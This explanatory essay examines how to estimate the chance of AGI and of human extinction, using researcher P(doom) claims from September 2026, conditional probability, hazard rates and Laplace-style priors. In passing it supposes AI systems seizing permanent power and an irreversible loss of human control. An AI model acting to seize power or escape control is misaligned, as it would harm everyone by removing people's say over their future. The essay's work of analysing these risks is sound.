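# How likely humanity is to build AGI if it does not go extinct, and why extinction risk is hard to estimate

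## The two probabilities and what they mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can. Human extinction is the death of every human being. People who work on AI, and a growing number who do not, estimate the probability of both events, although neither has a deadline or a precedent. Humans cannot build AGI once they are extinct, and some of the people trying to build it think it might cause extinction, so an estimate of one probability nearly always includes an assumption about the other.

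Such estimates became publicly disputed in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned and posted on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want from them), replied that Coxon was right and wrote of the risk, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He was worried about future systems and considered current risks low, Maxwell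 (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

Objections came within days, mostly about where the number had come from. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, whereas epidemiologists arguing about Covid had populations to study and earlier outbreaks to compare. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, wrote that nobody has a formula for the odds, including the frontier laboratories. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, gives odds of 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's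 how AI could kill us all*. Others stood by the warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Nobody can judge whether these estimates are guesswork without knowing what event each one covers, by what date, and in which sense of "probability".

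### What the extinction figures cover

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts forecast so vaguely that no outcome could prove them wrong. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), his remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger's claim has a measure (whether all humans die) and a deadline (ten years), but waiting is of little use because nobody would be left to check the forecast if it came true.

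Later accounts changed even this definite claim. Shendruk gave its deadline as 2030, but a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036; perhaps Coxon's "end of the decade" was confused with Hubinger's "next decade". Maxwell's summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post as Axios reproduced it. That condition changes the forecast, because a 10% chance of disaster without proper safeguards is compatible with a much smaller chance overall.

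Most of the figures people quote are looser, often with neither a date nor a definition. Insiders call them P(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or some similar catastrophe. Some people mean literal extinction, as Scribner noted, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Philosophers and safety researchers use a broader term, existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This would include a world in which AI systems hold power permanently and people have no say in what happens, even if all eight billion of them survive.

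In *My views on “doom”*, Paul Christiano (2023) explicitly distinguished dying from having a bad future, because people had misread his views by mixing the two. He thought there was a good chance of bad futures without extinction. People still mix them. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, warned in September 2026 of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably asked what outcome is similarly bad to extinction. The meaning of "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of existential risk, has also shifted. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses it only for extinction by AI, as he states at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Nathan Lambert thinks the probability of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but in his newsletter Interconnects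 he gave Hubinger credit for using the unambiguous phrase "kill all humans".

These differences are large enough to make people seem to disagree when they don't, and to hide some real disagreements. Shendruk defined P(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and then listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10% to 25%. But Amodei told Axios there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a much broader category than extinction. Hubinger's estimates show the same problem. Wright set Hubinger's new figure for extinction beside an older one of around 80%, which was for existential risk and had no ten-year limit. A reader could easily conclude from the two numbers that Hubinger had become far more hopeful, or that he makes up a new number each time. If, say, four in five of those existential catastrophes left people alive, the older estimate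 would imply a 16% chance of extinction at any date, which is consistent with "more than 10% within a decade".

### Frequency, credence and the numbers people start from

The word "probability" has two common uses. One is frequency, or how often something happens over many cases. A fair die lands on three in about one roll out of six, which anyone can check by rolling it thousands of times and counting. The odds of dying in a plane crash are also a frequency because, as Shendruk noted, they come from more than a century of aviation records. The other use is credence, which is one person's degree of belief. A juror who is 90% sure that the defendant committed the crime has a credence. The 90% isn't a frequency, because there is no long run of identical cases to count.

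Hubinger's figure can only be a credence. Gold recognised this and accepted that such numbers can help people compare their beliefs and revise them as they learn more. He objected that credences about AI extinction come from judgment, without supporting data.

Credences must obey the rules of probability, even without data. Someone who puts extinction by 2036 at 10% must put extinction by 2100 at 10% or more, because the later date includes the earlier one. They must also put existential catastrophe by 2036 at 10% or more, because extinction is one form of it. Estimates that break these rules are wrong whatever happens, though consistent estimates may still be far off.

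Much of the anger in September came from listeners hearing "probability" in its other sense. Axios wrote that inside a laboratory, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outside it sounds like a safety engineer's finding about an aircraft. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, considered the public's reading sensible, because most probabilities that people hear from experts, such as rain forecasts or the odds for an operation, come from well-understood procedures. If a financial adviser quoted a client a 0.05% chance of ruin and later admitted to having guessed, the client would feel cheated even if the guess had been sincere. Valentine's point is an objection to how researchers announce their credences, and it doesn't settle whether they should have them.

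A credence depends on the prior as well as the evidence. A prior is the probability a person assigns before taking the specific evidence into account. One common way to get a prior is from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. Suppose a doctor is estimating the chance that a patient has a disease. If 1 in 100 people of the patient's age have it, using them as the reference class gives a prior of 1%. The patient then tests positive, and sick people test positive ten times as often as healthy people. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating, multiplies the prior odds by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%. If the doctor had instead used people with the same cough, 1 in 10 of whom have the disease, the same test result would have raised the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%. Both calculations are correct, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine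 which reference class to use.

Doctors can usually find out which reference class better predicts a disease, but the choice is harder to check for AGI. Freitas Groff (2023) tried a range of reference classes for what AGI might do to humanity's position, and got priors from 5% to 60% for the control it would gain over the resources humans now hold. The odds of extinction were well below the expected degree of control. He called the exercise rough, which is consistent with how widely the priors varied.

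### What "if humanity does not go extinct" can mean

One more idea is necessary before the two probabilities can be put side by side. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. The chance that a die shows six is 1 in 6, but given that it shows an even number, the chance is 1 in 3, because only two, four and six remain possible. In general, the probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B:

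P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

To condition a probability on something, we discard every case where it is false and recalculate from the rest. For AGI and extinction, the result depends on which cases we discard.

In an invented example with 100 equally likely futures, humans go extinct in 5 of them before anyone builds AGI, perhaps through a war or a pandemic. In 10, humans survive but never build it. In the remaining 85, humans build AGI, and in 17 of those 85 they later go extinct.

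| Question | Futures that count | Of these, futures with AGI | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do humans ever build AGI? | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Do they, given no extinction before AGI? | 95 | 85 | 89.5% |
| Do they, given no extinction ever? | 78 | 68 | 87.2% |

The plain 85% is the probability that humanity builds AGI, with all dangers included. If we assume no extinction before AGI, we exclude only the 5 futures in which something else killed everyone first, and the probability becomes 85 out of 95, or 89.5%. If we assume no extinction ever, we also exclude the 17 futures in which humans built AGI and died out afterwards. That leaves 78 futures, 68 of them with AGI, or 87.2%.

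The gap between 89.5% and 87.2% is only about two points, but it grows as AGI becomes more dangerous. Suppose 68 of the 85 futures with AGI end in extinction instead of 17, and everything else stays the same. Given no extinction before AGI, the chance of AGI is still 85 out of 95. Given no extinction ever, only 27 futures count (the 17 in which humanity survives AGI and the 10 in which it never builds it), and the chance drops to 63%. If all 85 end in extinction, it drops to zero. So someone who thought humans would very likely build AGI, and was certain that it would then kill everyone, would have to report a zero chance of AGI given no extinction ever. This condition excludes the futures in which AGI kills everyone, so the resulting probability depends both on how likely people are to build AGI and on how likely they are to survive it.

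For that reason, this report uses "AGI, if humanity does not go extinct" to mean AGI given that extinction does not happen first. Under this definition, AGI is never built only if there is a lasting halt, in which humans survive but development ends permanently through a ban, a collapse, stagnation or choice. In the example, the chance of a lasting halt is 10 in 95, or 10.5%.

The phrase can also easily be read to mean "if humanity were somehow protected from extinction." That reading changes what happens in the futures where humanity would have died out, whereas conditioning only leaves them out. The 5 futures lost to early extinction would then stay in the count, and the answer would depend on what their inhabitants would have gone on to do. If all 5 would have built AGI, the total is 90 in 100, and if none would have, it is 85. The choice of reading hardly matters here because early extinction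 is rare, but it would matter a great deal to someone who expected a nuclear war to end humanity before AGI in half of all futures.

Humanity dies out in 22 of the same 100 futures, so the overall chance of extinction is 22%. If AGI is the cause in all 17 of the later cases, the chance that AGI kills everyone is 17%, and the chance that it does so given that someone builds it is 17 in 85, or 20%. Any of these three figures could be called P(doom), and people who quote one seldom say which they mean. Multiplying 0.95 (no extinction first) by 0.895 (AGI given that) and 0.20 (extinction given AGI) gives 0.17. Splitting the estimate this way lets two people who disagree about the 17% find out which factor they disagree about.

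The group of 10 makes sense only if the example has a time limit, however distant. Over an unlimited future every species presumably dies out, so a world that never builds AGI would eventually join the 5 that went extinct without it, and no world would count as a lasting halt.

### What counts as AGI

This counting assumes that an observer could tell whether a future contains AGI, but in 2026 informed people disagreed about whether AGI already existed.

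On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Elsewhere he said he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man named a definition or a test.

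On 4 September, the day after the launch, Bauschard (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* He wrote that Astra was a major advance in computer use, rapid learning and sustained reasoning, but that the public evidence did not yet show robust human-level intelligence across the full range of real life, or superiority at most economically valuable work. He called it "proto-AGI".

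His last criterion comes from OpenAI itself, whose 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra's results by that measure were uneven. 吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When will AGI really have arrived?") that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one built to resemble real office processes.

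Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. 吴 treated both results as genuine, with the lower score closer to a measure of the model alone and the higher a measure of a complete, specially tuned system. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

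Other definitions of AGI use different thresholds. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade systems by the share of skilled people they match across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of their paper counted "emerging" AGI as reached and "competent" AGI as still to come. The AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns, and Anthropic at how much it speeds up research, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"). Judgments of a system's ability also depend on how reliable it must be. Astra could work alone for about 12 hours on tasks it completed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed on 80% of them. People using incompatible definitions would keep disagreeing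 however capable a system became, so their disagreement does not prove that AGI has not arrived, contrary to Huxiu's argument that actually reaching it would end the debate.

The disagreement extends beyond the product launch. Months earlier, in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, that the evidence for human-level intelligence in existing systems was already clear. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world, which they consider the historical core of the idea of AGI. The two sides can agree on every test result and still disagree about which results AGI requires.

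The definition of AGI can affect a forecast more than anything else. If AGI is defined so that it already exists, all 100 futures contain it, its probability is 100%, and humanity can't go extinct before building it. Under a stricter definition, the probability can fall well below 89.5%. Suppose that in 15 of the 85 futures with AGI, progress stops at systems that do most intellectual work but never the hardest part, and humanity survives. Someone whose definition requires the hardest part would count these 15 as futures without AGI, which lowers the probability to 70 out of 95, or 74%, even though the futures themselves are the same.

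AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can is a demanding standard, and the September results fell short of it. The standard also has no clear threshold. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom 吴 cited, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point even in hindsight. Forecasters who want a date therefore have to replace the general idea with an exact test, and probabilities for different tests are not interchangeable.

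## Working without a deadline

Even with an exact test for AGI, the question of whether humanity will ever build it has no deadline, and neither does the question of whether humanity will ever go extinct. Statisticians who study lifetimes handle such questions with the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, a newborn is very unlikely to die at 105 because few people live that long, but the hazard rate at 105 is high because it applies only to people who reach that age, and few of them live much longer.

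The probability over a long period follows from the hazard. Let h(t) be the hazard at time t, and take an interval dt so short that h(t) barely changes within it. The chance that nothing happens in that interval is 1 − h(t)dt, which is practically equal to e^(−h(t)dt). A century passes without the event only if every one of its short intervals does, so the chances multiply, and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. If H is the total hazard from now on, added up over all future time, then

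P(the event ever happens) = 1 − e^(−H)

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same formula to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, which can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Hazards from separate sources also add up. Gan discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. Three companies at that cap would create a combined hazard of 0.36 a year, which is a 30% chance of catastrophe within the year.

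Over an unlimited future, any event whose yearly hazard stays above some fixed positive level is certain to happen. For example, a hazard of one in ten thousand a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 10 over a hundred thousand years, which gives a probability of 99.995%. If AGI and extinction each have a steady yearly chance and are considered separately, both have an eventual probability of 100%, however small those chances are, so the result is uninformative. The AGI figure is also wrong, because humanity could go extinct before building it.

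### Which event comes first

It is better to ask which of three events will end the wait for AGI first: people build it, humanity dies out, or a lasting halt begins. If, for illustration, the yearly rates were constant at 3% for AGI, 0.1% for extinction and 0.5% for a lasting halt, they would total 3.6% a year. The chance that AGI ended the wait would then be 3 in 3.6, or 83%, whichever year the wait ended. Extinction would come first in 3% of cases and a lasting halt in 14%.

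Dating a halt from the year it begins also avoids a problem with unlimited time. If humanity gives up AGI for good and dies out a million years later, the outcome still counts as a lasting halt, because the halt came first.

Now leave out the cases in which extinction comes first. AGI's share of what remains is 3/(3 + 0.5), or 86%. With a for the AGI rate, x for the extinction rate and s for the rate of lasting halts, the calculation is

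P(AGI, given that extinction does not come first) = [a/(a + x + s)] / [(a + s)/(a + x + s)] = a/(a + s)

The extinction rate x cancels out of the conditional chance of AGI. If x were ten times higher, at 1% a year, the plain chance of AGI would fall from 83% to 67%, but the conditional chance would still be 86%. Two people whose estimates of the extinction rate differ tenfold can therefore agree on the probability of AGI if humanity does not go extinct first, as long as they agree on how likely AGI is compared with a lasting halt.

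Medical statisticians call events like these competing risks, because the first to happen prevents the others. In *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data*, an analysis of COVID-19 patients, the competing events are death in hospital and discharge alive. A finite follow-up period needs one more factor, the chance that any of the events has happened by then. For AGI within t years, with constant rates,

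P(AGI comes first, within t years) = [a/(a + x + s)] × [1 − e^(−(a + x + s)t)]

| Years from now | AGI came first | Extinction came first | Lasting halt came first | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49% | 2% | 8% | 41% |
| 50 | 70% | 2% | 12% | 17% |
| 100 | 81% | 3% | 14% | 3% |
| No limit | 83% | 3% | 14% | 0% |

With a deadline, the cancellation is only approximate. If extinction does not come before AGI within 25 years, the chance of AGI by then is 50% at the original extinction rate and 53% at the tenfold rate. Extinction mostly removes futures that would otherwise have reached 25 years without AGI, so a slightly larger share of the remaining futures include AGI by then.

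The other reading of the question assumes that humanity is somehow protected from extinction. *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality*, a study of diabetes patients, describes the medical counterpart, which is the survival curve for one cause in a hypothetical world without the others. With constant rates and no deadline, the probability of AGI under this reading is the same 86%. If the rates change over time, the two readings can give different answers.

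### Where the cancellation fails

The extinction rate cancels because the odds of AGI rather than a halt are always the same in futures where neither has happened yet. Extinction removes some of these futures, but it doesn't change the proportions in which the rest end in AGI or a halt. The rates can rise or fall as long as the ratio of the AGI rate to the halt rate stays constant. Otherwise, the extinction rate affects the result.

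Suppose an obstacle keeps AGI out of reach for fifty years, after which its rate is 3%, while the other two rates apply throughout. The conditional chance of AGI drops from 86% to 66%, mainly because halts can happen during the fifty years when AGI can't. With this delay, a higher extinction rate also lowers the conditional chance, to 58% at the tenfold rate, because extinction during the delay removes futures in which humanity is still waiting for AGI, and those are likelier to end in AGI than the average future.

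The rates may also be linked. Gan divides the danger from AI into two parts, a distinction that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard builds up for every month that a model of a given capability is in the world. Step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the frontier moves, however quickly it gets there. Faster development packs more steps into each month, so anything that raises the AGI rate probably raises the extinction rate too. (Only extinction before AGI counts in the race.)

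To see the effect of a link, suppose the world is equally likely to be racing or cautious, and we don't know which. In the racing world, the yearly rates are 5% for AGI, 0.2% for a lasting halt and 0.2% for extinction. In the cautious world, they are 1%, 0.8% and zero. The average rates are the same as in the first example, 3%, 0.5% and 0.1%, but the conditional chance of AGI is 75% instead of 86%. This is because a cautious world builds AGI slowly, which leaves more time for a halt to come first, and a calculation from average rates misses this. If we raise extinction in the racing world tenfold, to 2%, the chance of AGI falls to 73%, because survival is now stronger evidence that the world was cautious. That increase in extinction risk changes the result by two points, while using average rates changes it by eleven.

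Temporary halts cause a bigger change than either of these. The model treats a halt as final, like a patient's death, but most proposed pauses are temporary. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Medicine also has a model for temporary events. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* contrasts competing risks with the "illness-death" model, which includes a transient state between the starting point and death.

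For AGI, the transient state would be a pause. If halts begin at a rate of 0.5% a year, as before, and each ends at a rate of 1% a year, a halt lasts a century on average unless extinction interrupts it. Humanity keeps resuming development until it either builds AGI or dies out. AGI comes first in 95% of cases and extinction in the other 5%, so AGI is certain if extinction does not come first. If one halt in five is permanent, permanent halts begin at a rate of 0.1% a year, and the chance of AGI given that extinction does not come first is 3/3.1, or 97%. So the rate s should include only halts that never end, which excludes bans or slumps that last for generations, and even a halt that has lasted two centuries may not be permanent.

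### Converting between horizons

People quote extinction risk per year, per decade, per century and for all time, and the figures are impossible to compare until they share a horizon. A risk of 10% a century does not become 100% over ten centuries, because the second century's 10% applies only to the 90% of futures that survived the first. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of extinction. In general, if the risk per period is p and stays the same, the risk over n periods is

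1 − (1 − p)^n

In the other direction, a 10% chance per century corresponds to 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105% a year. Multiplying the annual chance by the number of years is accurate enough while the result is small (0.1% a year is very nearly 1% a decade), but becomes badly wrong for larger results.

Such conversions assume that the hazard stays constant. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would also become at least 65% over a century if the same hazard continued for ten decades, but he did not say that it would. A ten-year figure sets a minimum for the hundred-year figure but otherwise does little to determine it. Someone who expects the danger to peak when AI first overtakes humans could put the risk at 10% for this decade and 12% for the century, while someone who expects it to keep growing could put it at 10% and 90%.

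### A hazard that falls fast enough

The chance that humanity ever goes extinct can stay below 100% only if the total hazard over all time is finite, which requires the yearly hazard to fall towards zero. If the hazard starts at 0.2% a year and shrinks by 2% every year, the total is 0.002/0.02 = 0.1, so the chance that extinction ever happens is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. Most of that risk, 8.3 percentage points, falls in the first century. If the hazard shrank by only 1% a year, the total would double to 0.2 and the all-time risk would be 18%.

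Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly hazard of extinction falls towards zero, but that alone is not enough. Suppose the hazard again starts at 0.2% a year but falls more and more slowly, to half that level after 100 years, a third after 200 and a tenth after 900. It approaches zero, yet its total over time grows without limit, so extinction is eventually certain. Half of all such futures have ended after 3,100 years and three quarters after about 102,000. A few centuries of data might not clearly distinguish this path from one where the total levels off, for which the all-time probability of extinction may be below 20%.

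In the simplest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the hazard, or yearly risk of catastrophe, depends on the level of technology. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if more advanced technology eventually brings the hazard down towards zero quickly enough. The model covers only man-made catastrophes. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant, and any constant hazard above zero eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnology again, and with enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe. On this reasoning, a lasting halt to AGI would spare humanity any danger from AGI but would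 not make humanity safe.

The hazard might also rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which the side effects of economic growth raise the extinction hazard in line with the logarithm of consumption. Steady exponential growth then adds the same amount to the hazard every year. The paper presents this as a conservative assumption, but the total hazard still grows faster than it would if the annual hazard were constant, and humanity cannot survive forever unless something reverses the trend.

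### The time of perils

Many people who think extinction is a serious risk this century also hope humanity will last millions of years. The two views are compatible only if the risk is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils", when a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century, and the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in six for the present one. He calls the second figure "an unsustainable level of risk". At one in six a century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries and less than a 3% chance of lasting twenty. Ord concludes that this period of high risk will probably end within a small number of centuries, because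 people will either reduce the risk or destroy themselves. He expects them to reduce it, since human action causes these risks and can address them.

In response, Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, asked how steep the fall would have to be. His main interest is whether preventing extinction is as valuable as some philosophers believe, but his model also shows how long a future humanity can expect. If the risk is a constant 20% a century, the expected number of further centuries is four. At a constant 0.1% it is 999. For a high risk now to coexist with a long future, the dangerous period has to be short and the risk afterwards has to be very low, and neither will do without the other. His formula gives these results for a dangerous period with a 20% risk per century:

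| Length of dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Expected further centuries, if later risk is 1% a century | Expected further centuries, if later risk is 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 65 | 641 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 14 | 111 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 4 | 4 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a good chance of a long life afterwards, but the second has almost none, no matter what would come after the year.

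Thorstad then questions whether such a fall is likely. The usual argument that risk is high is that new technology has given people unprecedented power to destroy. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same argument seems to imply that risk will rise. Sagan and Ord answer that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this answer short on detail and tests one part of it, the hope that nations will act together. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. It might then take extinction twenty times more seriously, but that is still far short of the change required. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risk at one in ten thousand for the century, and a hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague could probably reach Mars.

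Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best. It holds that as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they spend more on safety, and risk first rises and then falls. He made two objections to an early version by Aschenbrenner. The first was that it treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the feared risks come from technology. The second was that it assumed societies would spend the right amount on safety, which they seldom do when all countries share the benefit. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model, technology raises the hazard directly, and the best policy can still lower it fast enough for lasting survival to be possible. They believe this answers his criticism. It answers the first objection but not the second, because the result describes what a sensible planner would do and can't show that governments will do it.

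He deliberately left out the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This omission matters for anyone whose estimate comes mainly from AI. If most of the danger is step hazard, it stops once the steps are over, and a forecast of 20% risk this century and very little afterwards is at least coherent. The forecaster would still need a reason to expect that nothing equally dangerous comes next.

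The objection provides a check on anyone's figures, whoever is right about the future. Someone who accepts a one in six risk of catastrophe this century and puts the risk for all time at 30% gives humanity a 5 in 6 chance of getting through this century and a 70% chance of never having a catastrophe. If humanity gets through this century, its chance of lasting safety after 2100 must then be 0.70/0.833, or 84%. These figures imply that all later centuries combined are slightly less dangerous than this one. That may be true, but few people who give a figure for the century have said whether they believe it.

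### When the rate itself is unknown

All these examples assume that the hazard is known, but nobody knows it. Uncertainty about the hazard makes the answer less precise, and it also makes the average hazard decline as survival continues, even if the true hazard never changes.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, mentions two economists' views. Nicholas Stern used an extinction rate of 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this too high by at least a factor of ten. If we find 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, the average hazard today is 0.055% a year. Humanity is more likely to survive a thousand years at the lower rate, so if it does, the credence in the higher rate drops from 50% to 29% and the average hazard to 0.036%. If humanity survives five thousand years, the credence in the higher rate is about 1%, and the average hazard is close to 0.011%.

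This changes long-range estimates a great deal. The correct way to estimate humanity's chance of lasting five thousand years is to calculate it at each rate and average the results, which gives 31%. Almost all of that 31% comes from the possibility that the lower rate is the true one. Using the average rate of 0.055% throughout would give only 6%.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have longer futures ahead of them the longer they have already lasted. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this can arise even when the thing does not grow sturdier with age. For example, a radioactive atom of unknown type does not change before it decays, but each hour without decay is evidence against the short-lived types, so an observer expects it to last longer. If every rate from zero up to some maximum is equally credible at the start, the average hazard after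 a long time t without the event is about 1/t: roughly 1% a year after a century and 0.5% after two. Laplace's rule of succession is the same calculation for repeated trials.

The pattern also applies to AGI. In the example with a racing and a cautious world, fifty years with neither AGI nor extinction would reduce the credence in the racing world from 50% to 14%, and the average yearly rate of AGI from 3% to 1.6%. A long delay should therefore make people expect a longer remaining wait, even if AGI is getting no harder to build.

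The all-time probability of extinction is below 100% only if we give some credence to the true hazard falling fast enough for its total to be finite. A declining average hazard is not enough. In the example with Stern's and Ng's rates, the average levels off near 0.01% a year, which still makes extinction certain eventually. Even a hazard that declines as 1/t has an infinite total. Someone who gives 40% credence to a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, and 60% to the declining hazard whose all-time risk was 9.5%, should put the chance that humanity ever goes extinct at 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.095, or 46%. The constant hazard contributes 40 of those 46 percentage points, and would contribute the same if it were 1% or 0.001% a year.

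## Choosing a starting probability for an event without precedent

AGI in the full sense does not exist yet, and humanity has never gone extinct. Estimating either chance from past frequency would give zero, which can't be right because some things do happen for the first time. A forecaster needs to start with a prior above zero and lower the estimate as years pass without the event.

### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

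The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed one in 1814, when he asked how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day so far. He compared each day to drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back, without knowing what share of the balls are black. At the start, every share is equally likely. After n draws without a black ball, the chance that the next one is black is

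1/(n + 2)

We can see why by picking random points on a line from 0 to 1. The first point is the unknown chance of success. Each trial is another random point, and it succeeds if it lands below the first. After n failures, the first point is the lowest of n + 1. The next trial succeeds only if its point is the lowest of all n + 2, and a new random point has a 1 in n + 2 chance of that. We get the same answer if we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then divide the number of successes by the number of trials.

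Researchers usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without AGI. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, of AGI in the next year.

But a year is an arbitrary length for a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region where ten years of records show no earthquake. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. Her assistant treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they started from different priors. Before looking at any records, she would have given a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and he would have given it 1/11.

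The effect is worst at the start of a record. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out that in 1956, yearly trials would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. With two-year trials, the ten-year chance would have been 83%, and with monthly trials, 99%.

### A version that ignores the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil remove this dependence by making the trials ever shorter. If T uneventful years contain N trials, the next t years contain Nt/T trials of the same length. The chance that all of them are uneventful is a product of fractions, (N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) and so on, in which each denominator cancels the next numerator. What remains is (N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1). As N grows, this approaches

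P(no event in the next t years) = T/(T + t)

The Lindy effect leads to the same formula. Behind it is an average hazard that falls with time and is about 1/T per year after T uneventful years. Over the next t years this hazard adds up to the natural logarithm of (T + t)/T, so the chance of no event is T/(T + t). Ord adds that this holds only if rates arbitrarily close to zero are possible. Otherwise the average hazard levels off, as it did with Stern's and Ng's rates.

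For AGI, T is 70. The chance of no AGI in the next 30 years is 70/100, so the chance of AGI is 30%. That chance rises to 50% within 70 years and 93% within 1,000 years, and it approaches 100% as the period grows without limit.

The probability that a surviving humanity ever builds AGI approaches that limit of 100% because of an assumption. Sevilla and Erdil first looked for a prior over the event's rate that would stay the same whether we measured time in years or months. The only such prior is proportional to 1 divided by the rate, and it puts so much weight on tiny rates that, if the event has never happened, the calculation gives a 100% chance that it never will. They call this result absurd and avoid it by adding a "virtual success", an imaginary occurrence of the event. This addition, not the seventy years of AI research, changes the eventual probability from zero to 100%.

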